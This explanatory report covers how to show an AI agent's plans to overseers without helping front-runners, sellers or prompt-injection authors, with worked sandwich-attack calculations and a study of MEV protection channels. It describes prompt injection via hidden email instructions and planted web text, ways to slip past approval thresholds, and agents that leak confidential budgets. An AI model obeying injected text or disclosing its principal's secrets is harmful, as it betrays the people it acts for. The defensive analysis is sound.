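# Showing an AI agent's plans to overseers without exposing them to adversaries

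## What counts as a plan, who reads it and what each reader gains

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying things, trading, browsing the web, or writing and running code. Many agents consist of a language model, a set of tools such as a browser or a payment account, and code that connects them. An agent can take many steps between human checks, so the people responsible for it usually want to know what it is about to do. Other people want to know too. A trader can profit from knowing about an order that hasn't executed yet, a seller from knowing a buyer's price limit, and a fraudster from knowing which web pages the agent will read next.

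An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An overseer is anyone entitled to check or stop the agent: the principal, the deployer (the company that runs the agent as a service), the provider of the underlying model, an auditor or a regulator. An adversary is anyone whose knowledge of what the agent will do benefits them and harms the principal. A plan is any information that lets a reader predict the agent's next actions, whether the agent states it, a log records it or an observer infers it.

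An adversary under this definition need not be malicious. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a principal, an agent and an opponent, and separates what the agent can safely disclose from what the opponent could exploit. Even an honest and helpful answer can give the opponent something to exploit. For example, when a seller who is just an ordinary trading partner asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a candid reply helps the seller write the next offer.

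### The buying agent

One imagined agent supplies the examples from here on. A firm that services ventilation systems needs 2,000 air filters by the end of the month and tells its agent to pay at most 9.50 dollars apiece, or 19,000 dollars in all. The firm keeps its money in a cryptocurrency, while sellers want a token pegged to the dollar, so the agent has to swap one for the other on a blockchain before it can pay. It finds sellers by reading web pages and bargains with them by message. Along the way it gives out its plan in five forms:

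- a stated intention, which the agent writes before acting: swap for 17,600 dollar tokens, then order from seller B at 8.80 each;
- a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text the model writes while working towards an action, which here contains the ceiling, the deadline and a ranking of the sellers;
- a pending order, meaning a swap that the agent has prepared or sent but that has not executed. Once sent in the ordinary way, it waits in the mempool, a public area where anyone can read blockchain transactions before they go through;
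- a log after the fact, with the pages read, messages sent and payments made;
- a pattern of behaviour, such as reordering in the last week of every month or raising each offer by 20 cents.

The log records past actions, but it still counts as a plan. Someone who reads that the firm bought 2,000 filters in May, June and July can make a fair guess about its purchases in August.

### Why overseers want to see it

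Much of the argument for showing agents' activity to overseers comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents*. An identifier shows that an output, such as a payment request, came from an agent, and may show which one. It can carry an "agent card" that lists details such as the tools the agent can use and the goals its user has given it. In real-time monitoring, a person or program reads the agent's activity as it happens and can interrupt it. Logs keep a record of the activity for later.

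An overseer who wants to veto an action needs to see the plan beforehand, because a log of the action would come too late. In GovAI's blog summary *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggests flagging payments above a certain amount for the user to review. The longer paper compares this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. *AudAgent* (2025), which describes a tool for checking agents against privacy policies, similarly argues that users must see privacy risks in real time to intervene.

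Monitoring can also catch misbehaviour that the user missed. The firm knows that 2,000 filters arrived at a tolerable price, but it won't know that the agent gave a seller the firm's customer list in return for a discount unless someone reads the messages or, better, catches the idea in the reasoning trace before the agent sends anything. Because a monitor must decide immediately, Chan and colleagues expect it to work best for clear rules such as spending caps, tool permissions and leaks of sensitive data. The monitor need not store what it reads, which matters to business customers worried about trade secrets.

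Working out what went wrong after an incident takes more material. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the model reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the vulnerability but not whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues would allow redacted logs in incident reports but have developers and deployers keep complete logs for investigators, and keep them longer when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. Newer proposals would require at least as much. *Risks and Controls for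 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a record of the full chain of execution as a foundational control, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also calls for the agent's memory, the origin of its external data and its level of autonomy.

The agent's own account of events is no substitute. *Trilemma* (2026) examined the traces of 38 agents that had disclosed something they should have kept confidential. In every substantial trace, the agent weighed the risk beforehand, often at length, but then did not check the sentence it sent. One agent sent "private reason protected" minutes after describing its wording, in its reasoning, as "arguably revealing dislike".

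Letting overseers read plans also creates risks, as GovAI's researchers acknowledge. Chan and colleagues write that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users, and it is easier to collect because so much of it passes through the deployer. Governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. Tool providers that serve only approved agents could push users towards deployers who serve them badly. An overseer can therefore become an adversary using information it already has. For example, a deployer that starts selling filters already has the firm's price ceiling in its logs.

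They propose giving each reader the minimum access its purpose requires. Access can vary in detail (totals, records without names, or records with names) and in quantity (everything, the results of approved searches, or single records on request). Removing names looks like the weakest of these protections. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points to attacks that recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note that researchers re-identified people in datasets that AOL and Netflix had published voluntarily.

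### What the same information is worth to an adversary

A front-runner uses knowledge of someone's pending order to trade before it executes. For the filter purchase, the front-runner needs to know which tokens the firm is swapping, how many and when. It can then trade in the same direction first, which leaves the firm with a worse rate. It doesn't need to know why the firm wants dollars, and knowing about the order is no use to it once the order has gone through.

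The seller cares about the reasons. A ceiling of 9.50, a deadline, or a rival's offer of 8.80 stays useful to the seller throughout the bargaining and often afterward, since next month's ceiling will probably resemble this month's. Agents do reveal such information. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. Even after training against such leaks, models failed by overelaborating, or adding a supporting fact nobody had asked for to a legitimate request. The buying agent would do this if it asked for delivery on the 28th and added that a hospital contract starts on the 29th.

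In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will obey it as an instruction. An attacker who knows which comparison site the agent visits knows where to plant the text, and if they also know that the agent will next confirm a delivery address, they can guess what the text should request. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes a similar risk in network defence. If an agent told to contain suspicious machines in practice only checks a few indicators, an intruder who knows this can route activity around those indicators, or poison the incident notes the agent uses to plan.

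Planning data can leak what an agent values even when the agent never puts it in words. Some agents search a tree of possible actions and count how often they explore each branch. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who reads those counts can infer which targets the agent rates highly. If the buying agent's records show forty price checks on seller B and two on seller C, a salesman at B who sees them won't lower his price.

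### Four properties of a disclosure

The harm from disclosing a fact can depend on the setting, so it helps to describe every disclosure by who receives it, when, how precise it is, and whether the recipient can pass it on.

Designers can choose who sees information about an agent. Chan and colleagues observe that in a financial transaction, an agent's identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party, the company that runs the payment interface, or any combination of them. An agent card that lists the user's goals helps a bank check whether a payment fits its purpose. But if the seller sees a card listing the goal as "2,000 filters, at most 19,000 dollars", the seller learns the buyer's maximum price and has little reason to accept less.

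Timing matters most for the swap. The principal can veto it, and the front-runner can exploit it, only before it executes, so both want to see it in the same interval. The deployer, though, can inspect an order that the agent has prepared but not yet sent, before the front-runner can see it. Timing offers no similar protection for the ceiling, which is as useful to the seller on the last day of bargaining as on the first.

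Overseers often need less precision than they get. The GovAI summary notes that it may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. Adversaries can often manage with less too, because they infer the rest. If the agent swaps the full 19,000 before it starts to bargain, a seller who connects the transaction with the firm only has to divide by 2,000.

Huang and colleagues measure precision from the opponent's side. Each secret gets a weight w of 1, 2 or 3 for severity, and a score s of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for how much of it an opponent can recover from the agent's reply. Leakage is then

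L = Σ(w × s) / Σw.

Suppose the ceiling has weight 3, the deadline 2 and the name of a rival seller 1. A reply that reveals the deadline outright, hints at the ceiling and leaves out the rival scores (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.5. Average leakage across the test set was 19.3% for GPT-5.5 and 11.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The simulated opponent knew only the conversation. A real seller may also watch the blockchain or remember what happened last month, so the figures probably understate what such a seller could learn.

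The last property, whether the recipient can pass the information on, determines how long the other three stay true. An auditor who reads a trace on the deployer's premises receives the same text at the same time as one who takes a copy away, but the deployer no longer controls who reads the copy next. Ezell and colleagues include on-site access to the model among their options for investigators.

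### Publish the method, keep the key

Computer security has an old objection to relying on secrecy, which might seem to count against hiding an agent's plans. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military telegraphy, said that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, the secret value that sets the system up for particular messages, should keep it secure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) extended the idea to computers under the name "open design".

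The case for it depends on what happens when a secret gets out. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, calls secrets fragile because nobody can make them secret again once they get out. A key is short and easy to replace, unlike an algorithm, and he thinks public scrutiny is the only reliable way to find an algorithm's faults. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, adds that people can use different keys in different places, so a leaked key does only local damage. It also points out that anyone can calculate the odds of guessing a random key, but not those of guessing an algorithm.

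Some in the field think the slogan "no security through obscurity" goes too far. *Security Through Obscurity*, by a writer at CERIAS, Purdue University's security centre, who had helped to popularise the phrase, argues that hiding details increases an attacker's workload and the chance of detection, as long as it isn't the main defence. Priestley's *Obscurity as Security*, a 1999 essay on the technology site Slashdot, argued that openness had never applied to passwords and other data specific to one use, or to secrets that soon expire, such as wartime orders sent in Navajo. Readers replied that a password doesn't count as "obscurity". The disagreement about passwords is mostly about what "obscurity" means, but on short-lived secrets, one of the harshest critics conceded that information with a very short life might be an exception.

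By these tests, a pending action is more like the key than the method. Someone who learns about today's swap can hurt the firm today, but that doesn't tell them about next month's swap. The agent can change the action by splitting the order or picking another hour, and the action soon expires anyway. The method consists of the rule for choosing sellers, the list of tools, and the way the software checks an invoice. It stays in place for months, many people at the deployer and the model provider know it, and outsiders can improve it by finding its faults.

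The law professor Peter Swire reached a compatible answer by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and defenders. In Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, secrecy suits a military setting, where defenders can authenticate one another and a hierarchy puts defences in place. Openness suits systems with many outside users when it is impossible to warn only the friendly ones. The firm's swap fits the military description because only a handful of people could veto it, the deployer knows who they are, and showing it to strangers adds nobody who could help. A flaw in the purchasing software is the opposite case, since every other firm that runs the software needs to know about the flaw.

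The comparison with a key is imperfect because purchases aren't chosen at random. A guess at a 128-bit key has one chance in 2^128 of being right, but someone who knows that the firm reorders when its stock falls below 500, and who can estimate the stock, may hardly need to guess. The troopship in CITP's post is a closer analogy. It must physically cross the ocean, and its route has to stay secret because no better protection is available.

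A price ceiling makes a worse key than a swap because it stays the same from one conversation to the next. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares hidden defences to a pit covered with leaves. The pit works on the first trespasser, but survivors tell their friends, and the defender then has to dig new pits elsewhere. A seller can likewise probe the buying agent in twenty conversations under twenty names, but the firm can't keep changing its true ceiling. The reasoning trace poses a different problem because it mixes method and key in the same paragraphs.

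Some parts of the method are also risky to publish. Hall and colleagues point out that many AI systems optimise for a metric and that disclosing the metric can make it easier to game. They find no good analogue for this problem in security. Approval rules have a similar weakness. If the firm announces that a person reviews every payment above 5,000 dollars, a dishonest seller will split the bill for 17,600 into four invoices of 4,400.

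The table below applies this to the filter purchase. A dot means that an item useful to an overseer is also useful to that adversary.

| What the agent gives out | What an overseer does with it | Front-runner | Seller | Author of a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | The principal vetoes the purchase before it happens | ● Learns the size and direction of the swap before the agent sends it | ● Learns that it has won and stops conceding | ● Learns which page or message the agent will read next |
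| Reasoning trace | A monitor catches misbehaviour; an investigator finds where a decision went wrong | ● Learns the size and timing, if the trace is readable before the swap | ● Learns the ceiling, the deadline and rival offers | ● Learns how the agent chooses sellers and tools |
| Pending order | The deployer stops an unusual payment before the agent sends it | ● Has all it needs until the swap executes | ● Can estimate the budget | Gains little |
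| Log after the fact | An auditor reconstructs the purchase | Gains little from a swap that has executed | ● Learns last month's price and concessions | ● Learns which sites the agent visits |
| Pattern of behaviour | A monitor flags a departure from habit | ● Can predict the date and size of the next swap | ● Can predict how fast the offers will rise | ● Learns where to plant text in advance |

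## Pending trades: what a front-runner does with a visible order

To make the filter payment, the buying agent swaps ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for dollar tokens. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no bank or broker in charge. Some automated traders profit by reading the orders waiting to be added to it.

### From wallet to block

A transaction goes through three stages, which *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026) calls submission, storage and inclusion. The agent's wallet first signs a message that names the exchange, the amount to swap and the fee offered, and sends it to a node, one of the computers on the network. The node passes the message to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs, and soon nodes all over the network hold it in the mempool, where it waits. Finally, someone puts it in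 a block, a batch of transactions that execute in a set order.

The mempool is public because the network has no central desk that takes orders. Whoever produces the next block must receive the transaction, and nodes need to read it to check the signature and the sender's balance. Bitcoin launched with a public mempool in 2009, and Ethereum did the same in 2015. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of transactions mattered little while people mostly made payments. On an exchange it matters a lot, because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Hiding everything isn't an obvious remedy. *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions* (2025) notes that financial applications need some public data and that fully private mempools make markets inefficient.

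Ethereum has no rule that the first order to arrive executes first. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes a supply chain in which searchers watch the mempool for orders they can profit from and work out where to place their own trades. Builders combine those trades with everyone else's into blocks, then pay proposers, who add blocks to the chain, to choose theirs. A searcher can therefore pay for a place just ahead of the buying agent's swap. The Glamsterdam upgrade, planned for the second half of 2026, will write the split between builders and proposers into Ethereum's rules, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target*.

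### Bots in the dark forest

In ordinary markets, front-running typically means that a broker trades ahead of a client's order, often illegally, using information that other people don't have. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) documented bots doing it on Ethereum, where anyone can see pending orders. The bots competed for position by offering higher fees. In one contest, a bot raised its bid by 15%, and a rival topped it 55 milliseconds later. Daian and colleagues counted at least 6 million dollars of revenue from one narrow kind of trade that they could measure cleanly. They named the gain available from choosing the order of transactions "miner extractable value", after the miners who then built Ethereum's blocks. It is now called maximal extractable value, or MEV, because others share in it.

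A year later, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, described an attempt to rescue tokens worth about 12,000 dollars that someone had sent to the wrong place. Anyone could have taken the tokens by calling a certain function on the exchange, but nobody had in about eight hours. The rescuers knew that some bots copy any profitable transaction, substitute their own address and pay to go first, so they hid the call in a pair of contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) that worked only in combination. Under time pressure, they let the second transaction slip into a later block. The rescuers' own transaction pointed a bot to the tokens, and it took them within seconds.

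### The sandwich, step by step

A front-runner who finds a large swap in the mempool can buy just before the victim's purchase and sell just after it. This is a sandwich attack, and it works because of how the exchange sets its prices.

On an exchange such as Uniswap, a trader swaps with a pool that holds two tokens. In the simplest design, the pool holds x of one token and y of the other and keeps the product x × y constant. A trader who puts in an amount d of the first token therefore takes out

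y × d / (x + d)

of the second. Each purchase leaves the pool with more of the first token and less of the second, so the next buyer gets a worse rate.

The filter swap sells ether, but the sums are easier to follow when the money goes the other way. Suppose the firm wants to refill its holding of ether and has the agent spend 60,000 USDC, one of the dollar tokens. The pool holds 3,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ether, which makes the starting price 3,000. Leaving fees aside for now, the agent would receive 1,000 × 60,000 / 3,060,000 = 19.61 ether if nobody interfered. A searcher who has seen the order interferes as follows:

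1. The attacker buys first, also with 60,000 USDC, and receives the 19.61 ether. The pool now holds 3,060,000 USDC and 980.39 ether.
2. The agent's order executes and brings in 980.39 × 60,000 / 3,120,000 = 18.85 ether. That leaves 3,120,000 USDC and 961.54 ether in the pool.
3. The attacker sells the 19.61 ether back and receives about 62,350 USDC.

The attacker has cleared about 2,350 USDC, and the agent has 0.75 ether less than it would have had. More money in front means more profit. The formulas of Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, give the profit from putting in a ahead of a victim who puts in v as

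a × v × (2x + v + a) / ((x + a)² + a × v).

As a grows without limit, this approaches v. With no fee and unlimited funds, the attacker would end up with nearly all of the agent's 60,000.

Early attackers risked having their transactions land in the wrong place in the block. The research organisation Flashbots changed that. Its founding statement, *Frontrunning the MEV crisis*, proposed to make the extraction of this value open and fair, and to spread the benefits. Its system let searchers submit several transactions as a bundle in a fixed order, so an attacker could place the victim's transaction between two of their own with almost no risk, as Heimbach and Wattenhofer observe. In April 2021, attackers sandwiched more than 84,000 transactions on Uniswap.

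The attacks have continued since. Heimbach and colleagues count 1.79 million sandwich attacks by 195 bots on orders in Ethereum's public mempool between July 2023 and June 2026. The attacker made money in 98.9% of them, before transaction costs, with a median profit of around 10 dollars. But the daily number of attacks has dropped sharply. The share of swaps sent through the public mempool fell from 60% to under 20% over the same three years, as traders moved to private channels, which carry a transaction to the builders without showing it in the mempool.

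The attackers also reveal their own plans. In June 2026, someone lured one of the best-known sandwich bots into a trap and drained about $7.5 million from it (Torpey, 2026, *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot ‘Jaredfromsubway’ Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*).

### The price tolerance tells the attacker how far to go

In practice the agent would put a limit on its order. Prices move while a transaction waits, so a trader sets a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall from the expected amount that it will accept. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent's order executes only if it brings in at least 19.41 ether, and otherwise it fails.

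The limit protects the agent, but it is also part of the order that everyone can read. It amounts to the agent's reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. An attacker can calculate the exact sum that pushes the agent down to 19.41 ether and no further. If s is the tolerance, that sum is the value of a that solves

(x + a) × (x + a + v) = x × (x + v) / (1 − s).

Here it comes to about 15,260 USDC, and the attacker makes a profit of about 610 USDC. The agent's trade has the same size, direction and pool as before, but the tighter slippage tolerance cuts the attacker's profit by three quarters.

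Fees reduce the profit further, because the attacker pays them on both trades. The table shows the results with no fee and with the 0.3% fee that Uniswap charged in Heimbach and Wattenhofer's model.

| Attack on the 60,000 USDC order | Agent receives, no fee | Attacker clears, no fee | Agent receives, 0.3% fee | Attacker clears, 0.3% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.61 ether | – | 19.55 ether | – |
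| 60,000 USDC in front, no limit on the order | 18.85 ether | 2,350 USDC | 18.80 ether | 1,980 USDC |
| As much as a 1% tolerance allows | 19.41 ether | 610 USDC | 19.35 ether | 520 USDC |
| As much as a 0.5% tolerance allows | 19.51 ether | 310 USDC | 19.45 ether | 260 USDC |

Without any limit, the fee alone would not prevent a ruinous attack. By the same formulas, the attacker's best move would be to put in about 17 million USDC and take about 43,000 of the agent's 60,000, while the pool's investors collected most of the rest. The tolerance therefore affects how much the agent can lose more than any other detail in the order. According to Heimbach and colleagues, at least one trading service, MEVBlocker, removes the tolerance before showing pending swaps to searchers, who can then bid to place harmless trades behind them. Hiding the tolerance wouldn't help much if the agent always used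 the exchange's suggested setting, since an attacker could guess that.

Whether an attack is profitable depends on the size of the order relative to the pool. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) finds sandwiches far more profitable in pools with little money in them. In the example, the attacker's two fees cancel out the profit on any order below roughly 0.3% of the pool, or about 9,000 USDC, whatever the tolerance. In a pool ten times as deep, even the 60,000 order would be unprofitable to attack. The filter payment of 17,600 is large enough to attack in the original pool. At a 1% tolerance, the attacker would make about 90 dollars, and the firm would be 176 dollars short of seller B's invoice. If the firm split the payment into two swaps of 8,800, each would be just too small to attack profitably, provided the price recovered in between and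 nobody attacked them together.

An agent can respond by setting the tolerance close to zero, but ordinary price movements then make the order fail. Heimbach and Wattenhofer examined 120,000 Ethereum blocks from January 2021. They estimate that an order in the pool for USDC and ether would fail in one block in a hundred at a tolerance of about 0.27%, and in one in twenty at about 0.1%. The agent still pays part of the transaction fee when an order fails, and the failed order leaves a public record that the agent wants to trade.

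They suggest setting the tolerance low enough that the most an attacker could gain is less than the cost of two transactions, as long as the expected cost of failures stays below that of an attack. At 4 dollars per transaction, this was always possible in the eight pools they tested for trades of up to 10,000 dollars, but not always for trades of 100,000. For the 60,000 dollar order, the rule gives a tolerance of 8/60,000, or 0.013%, which is less than the pool's average price movement from one block to the next. The right tolerance depends so much on the trade and the pool that an agent that calculates it for each trade has an advantage over one that uses a fixed setting.

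### When announcing a trade helps

The readers considered so far all want to trade ahead of the order. But according to an older argument in finance, traders can gain by announcing their orders in advance, which economists call sunshine trading. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) argues that announcing an order signals that it isn't based on private information, so dealers who would otherwise worry that the trader knew something can offer a better price. The announcement also lets others prepare to supply what the trader wants. In the paper's model, traders who announce usually pay less, while everyone else may gain or lose.

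*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a trader who has to sell and whose rivals know it. The rivals sell too, drive the price down, and buy back afterwards. The distressed trader gets less for the asset, and the market becomes illiquid just when sellers need buyers. Rivals can even profit from triggering the crisis that forces the sale.

Index funds are a good test of sunshine trading, because many of them make large trades that everyone can see coming. When the publisher of a stock index announces a change to its list, the funds that track it have to buy the added stocks. Li's *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* finds that funds that track such public indices and trade entirely on the day of the change pay 67 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in execution costs, three times what institutions pay on trades of similar size. They pay this much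 even though they aren't acting on private information, which should make sunshine trading suit them. Funds that use indices of their own design, and so avoid the announcement, save 30 basis points, as Li reports in another version of the paper. A small group that spreads its trades over ten days saves 34.

Those 67 basis points probably overstate the damage from the announcement. According to the trade publication ETF Stream, the shares rise by that much in the five days before the change, but only 20 basis points of the rise disappear within 20 days. More of the rise would probably reverse if front-runners alone had caused it. ETF Stream also objects that the research leaves out the tools fund managers can use to reduce these costs. But the comparison between funds is harder to dismiss, and the savings from spreading trades out suggest that a rigid timetable costs a fund about as much as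 publicity does.

*On the hidden costs of passive investing* (2025) reaches a similar result with game theory. A fund that buys a small part of its shares gradually in advance does better, by hundreds of basis points, than one that buys everything at the scheduled time. Another trader can also earn several hundred basis points by buying after the announcement and selling to the fund at that time. This trader both front-runs the fund and supplies it with liquidity. Competition among such traders would push down what they can charge, so their number matters to the fund.

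Sunshine trading therefore looks most promising when the announcer clearly has no inside knowledge, can still wait or cancel the trade, and gives enough notice for many liquidity suppliers to compete. Predatory traders have the advantage when the announcer has a known deadline in a thin market with a few well-funded rivals.

By these criteria, the mempool is a bad place to announce a trade. The notice lasts seconds, and the liquidity pool's formula charges everyone the same rate, so the agent gets no discount for being uninformed. Searchers compete for the place in front of the order, and the money they bid goes to builders and proposers. Competition can help the agent in the systems Algithami describes, where specialised traders called solvers compete to fill an order on the best terms. These systems can return some of the value to the user.

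A case from November 2026 suggests that longer notice isn't enough by itself. Borrowers had taken out all the money in a lending programme run by the crypto protocol Sky, so depositors couldn't withdraw, and their deposit tokens sold at a discount on an exchange. When Sky's founder repaid 3 million dollars, it was withdrawn within seconds. About half went to one depositor and most of the rest to bots that exploited the price gap between the exchange and the programme. Toon (2026), in *Is Sky Frontier Foundation’s $25M payment plan another gift to MEV bots?*, reports that a foundation linked to Sky then proposed repaying 25 million and put the plan to a vote. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the crypto company Gnosis, replied that a "naive repayment" would mostly enrich bots, and suggested using the money to correct the exchange price instead. The proposal went to the vote unchanged. Voters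 needed to see the plan to approve it, so it was published where the bots' owners could also read it.

### What recent work advises for agents

*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that AI agents had made over 140 million blockchain payments by early 2026, worth 43 million dollars in total, or about 31 cents each. Just sending dollar tokens to a seller doesn't move an exchange price, so a front-runner has nothing to sandwich. The advice below matters for swaps and other actions whose result depends on what executes first.

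Algithami treats the public mempool as hostile by default. An agent should avoid broadcasting a valuable action there unless it has planned the action and its limits with front-runners in mind. The survey recommends treating the minimum output and the choice of pool as security parameters. The buying agent's firm should therefore cap the tolerance in code, where a persuasive web page or a hasty model decision can't loosen it. Algithami also suggests splitting large orders and varying their timing, since agents tend to repeat themselves. Private channels keep searchers from seeing the order, but the agent has to trust whoever runs the channel.

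A transfer of funds can reveal an order before the agent writes it. Suppose the firm's money is on one blockchain and the best exchange rate is on another. The agent has to send the money across a bridge, a service that moves tokens between chains, and anyone can see the transfer leave. Ye and colleagues point out that an attacker can guess the coming trade and buy on the second chain before the money arrives. In measurements they cite, cross-chain trades that used a bridge took 242 seconds on average, against 9 seconds for traders who already held funds on both chains. A tight tolerance still limits the loss once the agent trades, but sending the final swap through a private channel doesn't hide the plan, because the transfer has already revealed it. Keeping some money on the second chain lets the agent trade without that transfer. In the paper's tests, moderate randomness in the agent's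 behaviour cut its exposure by more than half at a modest cost in profit.

Overseers can still check the swap before the agent sends it, and some wallets can make that check binding. Algithami describes wallets that split signing power between several parties, so that none can approve a transaction alone. The firm could give one share to the agent and another to a checking service that refuses to sign any swap that is over budget or has too loose a tolerance.

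## Pending trades: private channels and encrypted queues

After the checking service signs the swap, the agent still has to get it into a block without a searcher trading ahead of it. The agent can use a private channel, as traders now do for most swaps on Ethereum, and trust the few parties who see the order there. Or it could use an encrypted mempool, where nobody can read the order until the network has fixed its place in the queue. An encrypted mempool could remove the need for many of the trusted parties, but Ethereum's developers haven't agreed to build one.

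### Whom the firm has to trust

A wallet sends its transactions to the network through a server called an RPC endpoint. A private endpoint on Ethereum forwards them only to block builders, who have to read a swap to place it in a block. Any of these builders could trade ahead of the swap, so the protection depends on their good conduct.

Other blockchains require users to trust different parties or rules. Base and Arbitrum, two networks that run on top of Ethereum, each have a single sequencer, an operator that receives every transaction and decides the order. Outsiders can't see its queue, but users can't choose a different sequencer. Solana and Monad have no public mempool. Each transaction goes to the validators (the computers that add blocks) whose turn is next, so users have to trust whichever validators those are. Solana uses this design mainly for speed. Tron has a public mempool and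 a stated rule that transactions are executed in order of arrival, so users have to trust that rule.

In all of these designs, the wallet or trading app that prepares the transaction sees it before anyone else does.

### Auctions that reveal part of an order

Some private channels on Ethereum show orders to searchers on purpose. A large purchase leaves the pool's price out of line with other exchanges, and whoever trades immediately afterwards can profit from the gap. This is called back-running, and it doesn't worsen the price the agent gets. In an order-flow auction, searchers bid for the right to back-run an order, and the user receives part of the proceeds. The operator rejects any bid that would put a trade in front of the order.

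A searcher has to know something about an order to value it, though, and what helps with a back-run also helps with a sandwich. Heimbach and colleagues compare how the main auctions limit what they reveal:

- MEV-Share, which Flashbots operates, lets the user choose hints that range from a few details to the whole transaction. Every transaction has a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from its contents. MEV-Share hashes the fingerprint a second time before publishing it, so that searchers can refer to the order without identifying it.
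- MEVBlocker, besides removing the slippage tolerance, mixes real orders with decoys and doesn't show searchers an order that is unlikely to be worth back-running.
- Blink shows the full transaction, but only to searchers it has approved. Merkle, which worked the same way, merged into Blink in 2026.

MEV-Share and MEVBlocker limit how precisely they disclose orders, while Blink limits who receives them. If a searcher approved by Blink misbehaves or passes the feed to someone else, nothing in the order itself slows the attack.

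### Sandwiches on protected orders

Heimbach and colleagues searched six blockchains for sandwiches on orders that had some such protection, from July 2023 to June 2026. They couldn't just look for a purchase directly before a victim and a sale directly after it, since an attacker who can't see the whole order often has to place those trades by guesswork. They used three rules instead:

1. One trader buys in a pool and later sells back the same amount, to within 1%. Someone else's purchase lies in between. On Ethereum and similar chains, the sale must follow within five blocks.
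2. A transaction can't be both a victim and part of an attack.
3. The attacker must be persistent, with at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable. Sandwich trades must also make up at least a quarter of all its swaps.

The last rule excludes traders who buy and sell so often that some of their trades surround another trader's by chance. It also excludes occasional attackers, so a count of zero means that no habitual attacker was detected.

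| Network | Who can read the order early | Sandwiches | Bots | Net profit, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, private orders | Builders; in auctions, also the operator and searchers | 30,607 | 7 | 255,000 |
| Ethereum, private orders exposed by a dropped block | Anyone who received the block | 2,576 | 93 | 172,000 (from under half of the attacks) |
| Tron | Everyone | 38,567 | 12 | 643,000 |
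| Base | The sequencer | 1,889 | 4 | 2,400 |
| Solana | The next few validators | 28.0 million | 8,631 | 345.2 million |
| Arbitrum | The sequencer | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | The next few validators | 0 | 0 | – |

The attackers made more than 346 million dollars in profit in total, nearly all of it on Solana. Arbitrum works much like Base, and Monad much like Solana, so the zeros for Arbitrum and Monad don't show that their designs are safer. Monad had also been running for only seven months when the data ended, whereas attacks on Solana began years after it launched.

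The Ethereum attackers seem to have had only partial information. In a typical public sandwich attack, the attacker's trades are right next to the victim's. In the attacks on private orders, the first trade came a median of 58 transactions before the victim's and the second a median of 131 after. When the trades are that far apart, a stranger's trade in the same pool can spoil the attack. Such trades occurred in 96% of the unprofitable attacks but only 22% of the profitable ones. Still, about 92% of the attacks made money before fees. The code and history of the seven bots suggest that one operator controlled them all.

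### How the orders got out

**Auctions.** The attacks on Ethereum weren't concentrated in any particular builder's blocks, although builders were the obvious suspects because they read every private order. Heimbach and colleagues then compared the victims with records from the auctions and found that 63% of the victims appeared in at least one auction.

If the agent's wallet sends the same signed swap to both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, each auction can undo the other's protection. A searcher who subscribes to both can hash each fingerprint from MEVBlocker once more and look for the result in MEV-Share's feed. A match shows that the order is not a decoy and lets the searcher combine the details from the two feeds. Of the victims that appeared in any auction's records, 28% appeared in those of both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker.

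Blink's records included 62% of those victims, and a third appeared nowhere else. The approved searchers could read everything there, so no such trick was necessary. The information was available in the auctions before the trades executed, but Heimbach and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the attacker got the orders there. The Blink records also begin only in August 2025.

Many of these users had little to gain from the auction. About 68% of the victims traded in the only active pool for their pair of tokens, so there was no second pool for a direct back-run. Heimbach and colleagues could rule out a profitable back-run for 62% of victims whose trade was in the same block as the attacker's first trade. The firm should use an auction only when a back-run is likely to pay for a refund, and otherwise use a channel that shows the order only to builders. It should also send each order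 through only one auction at a time.

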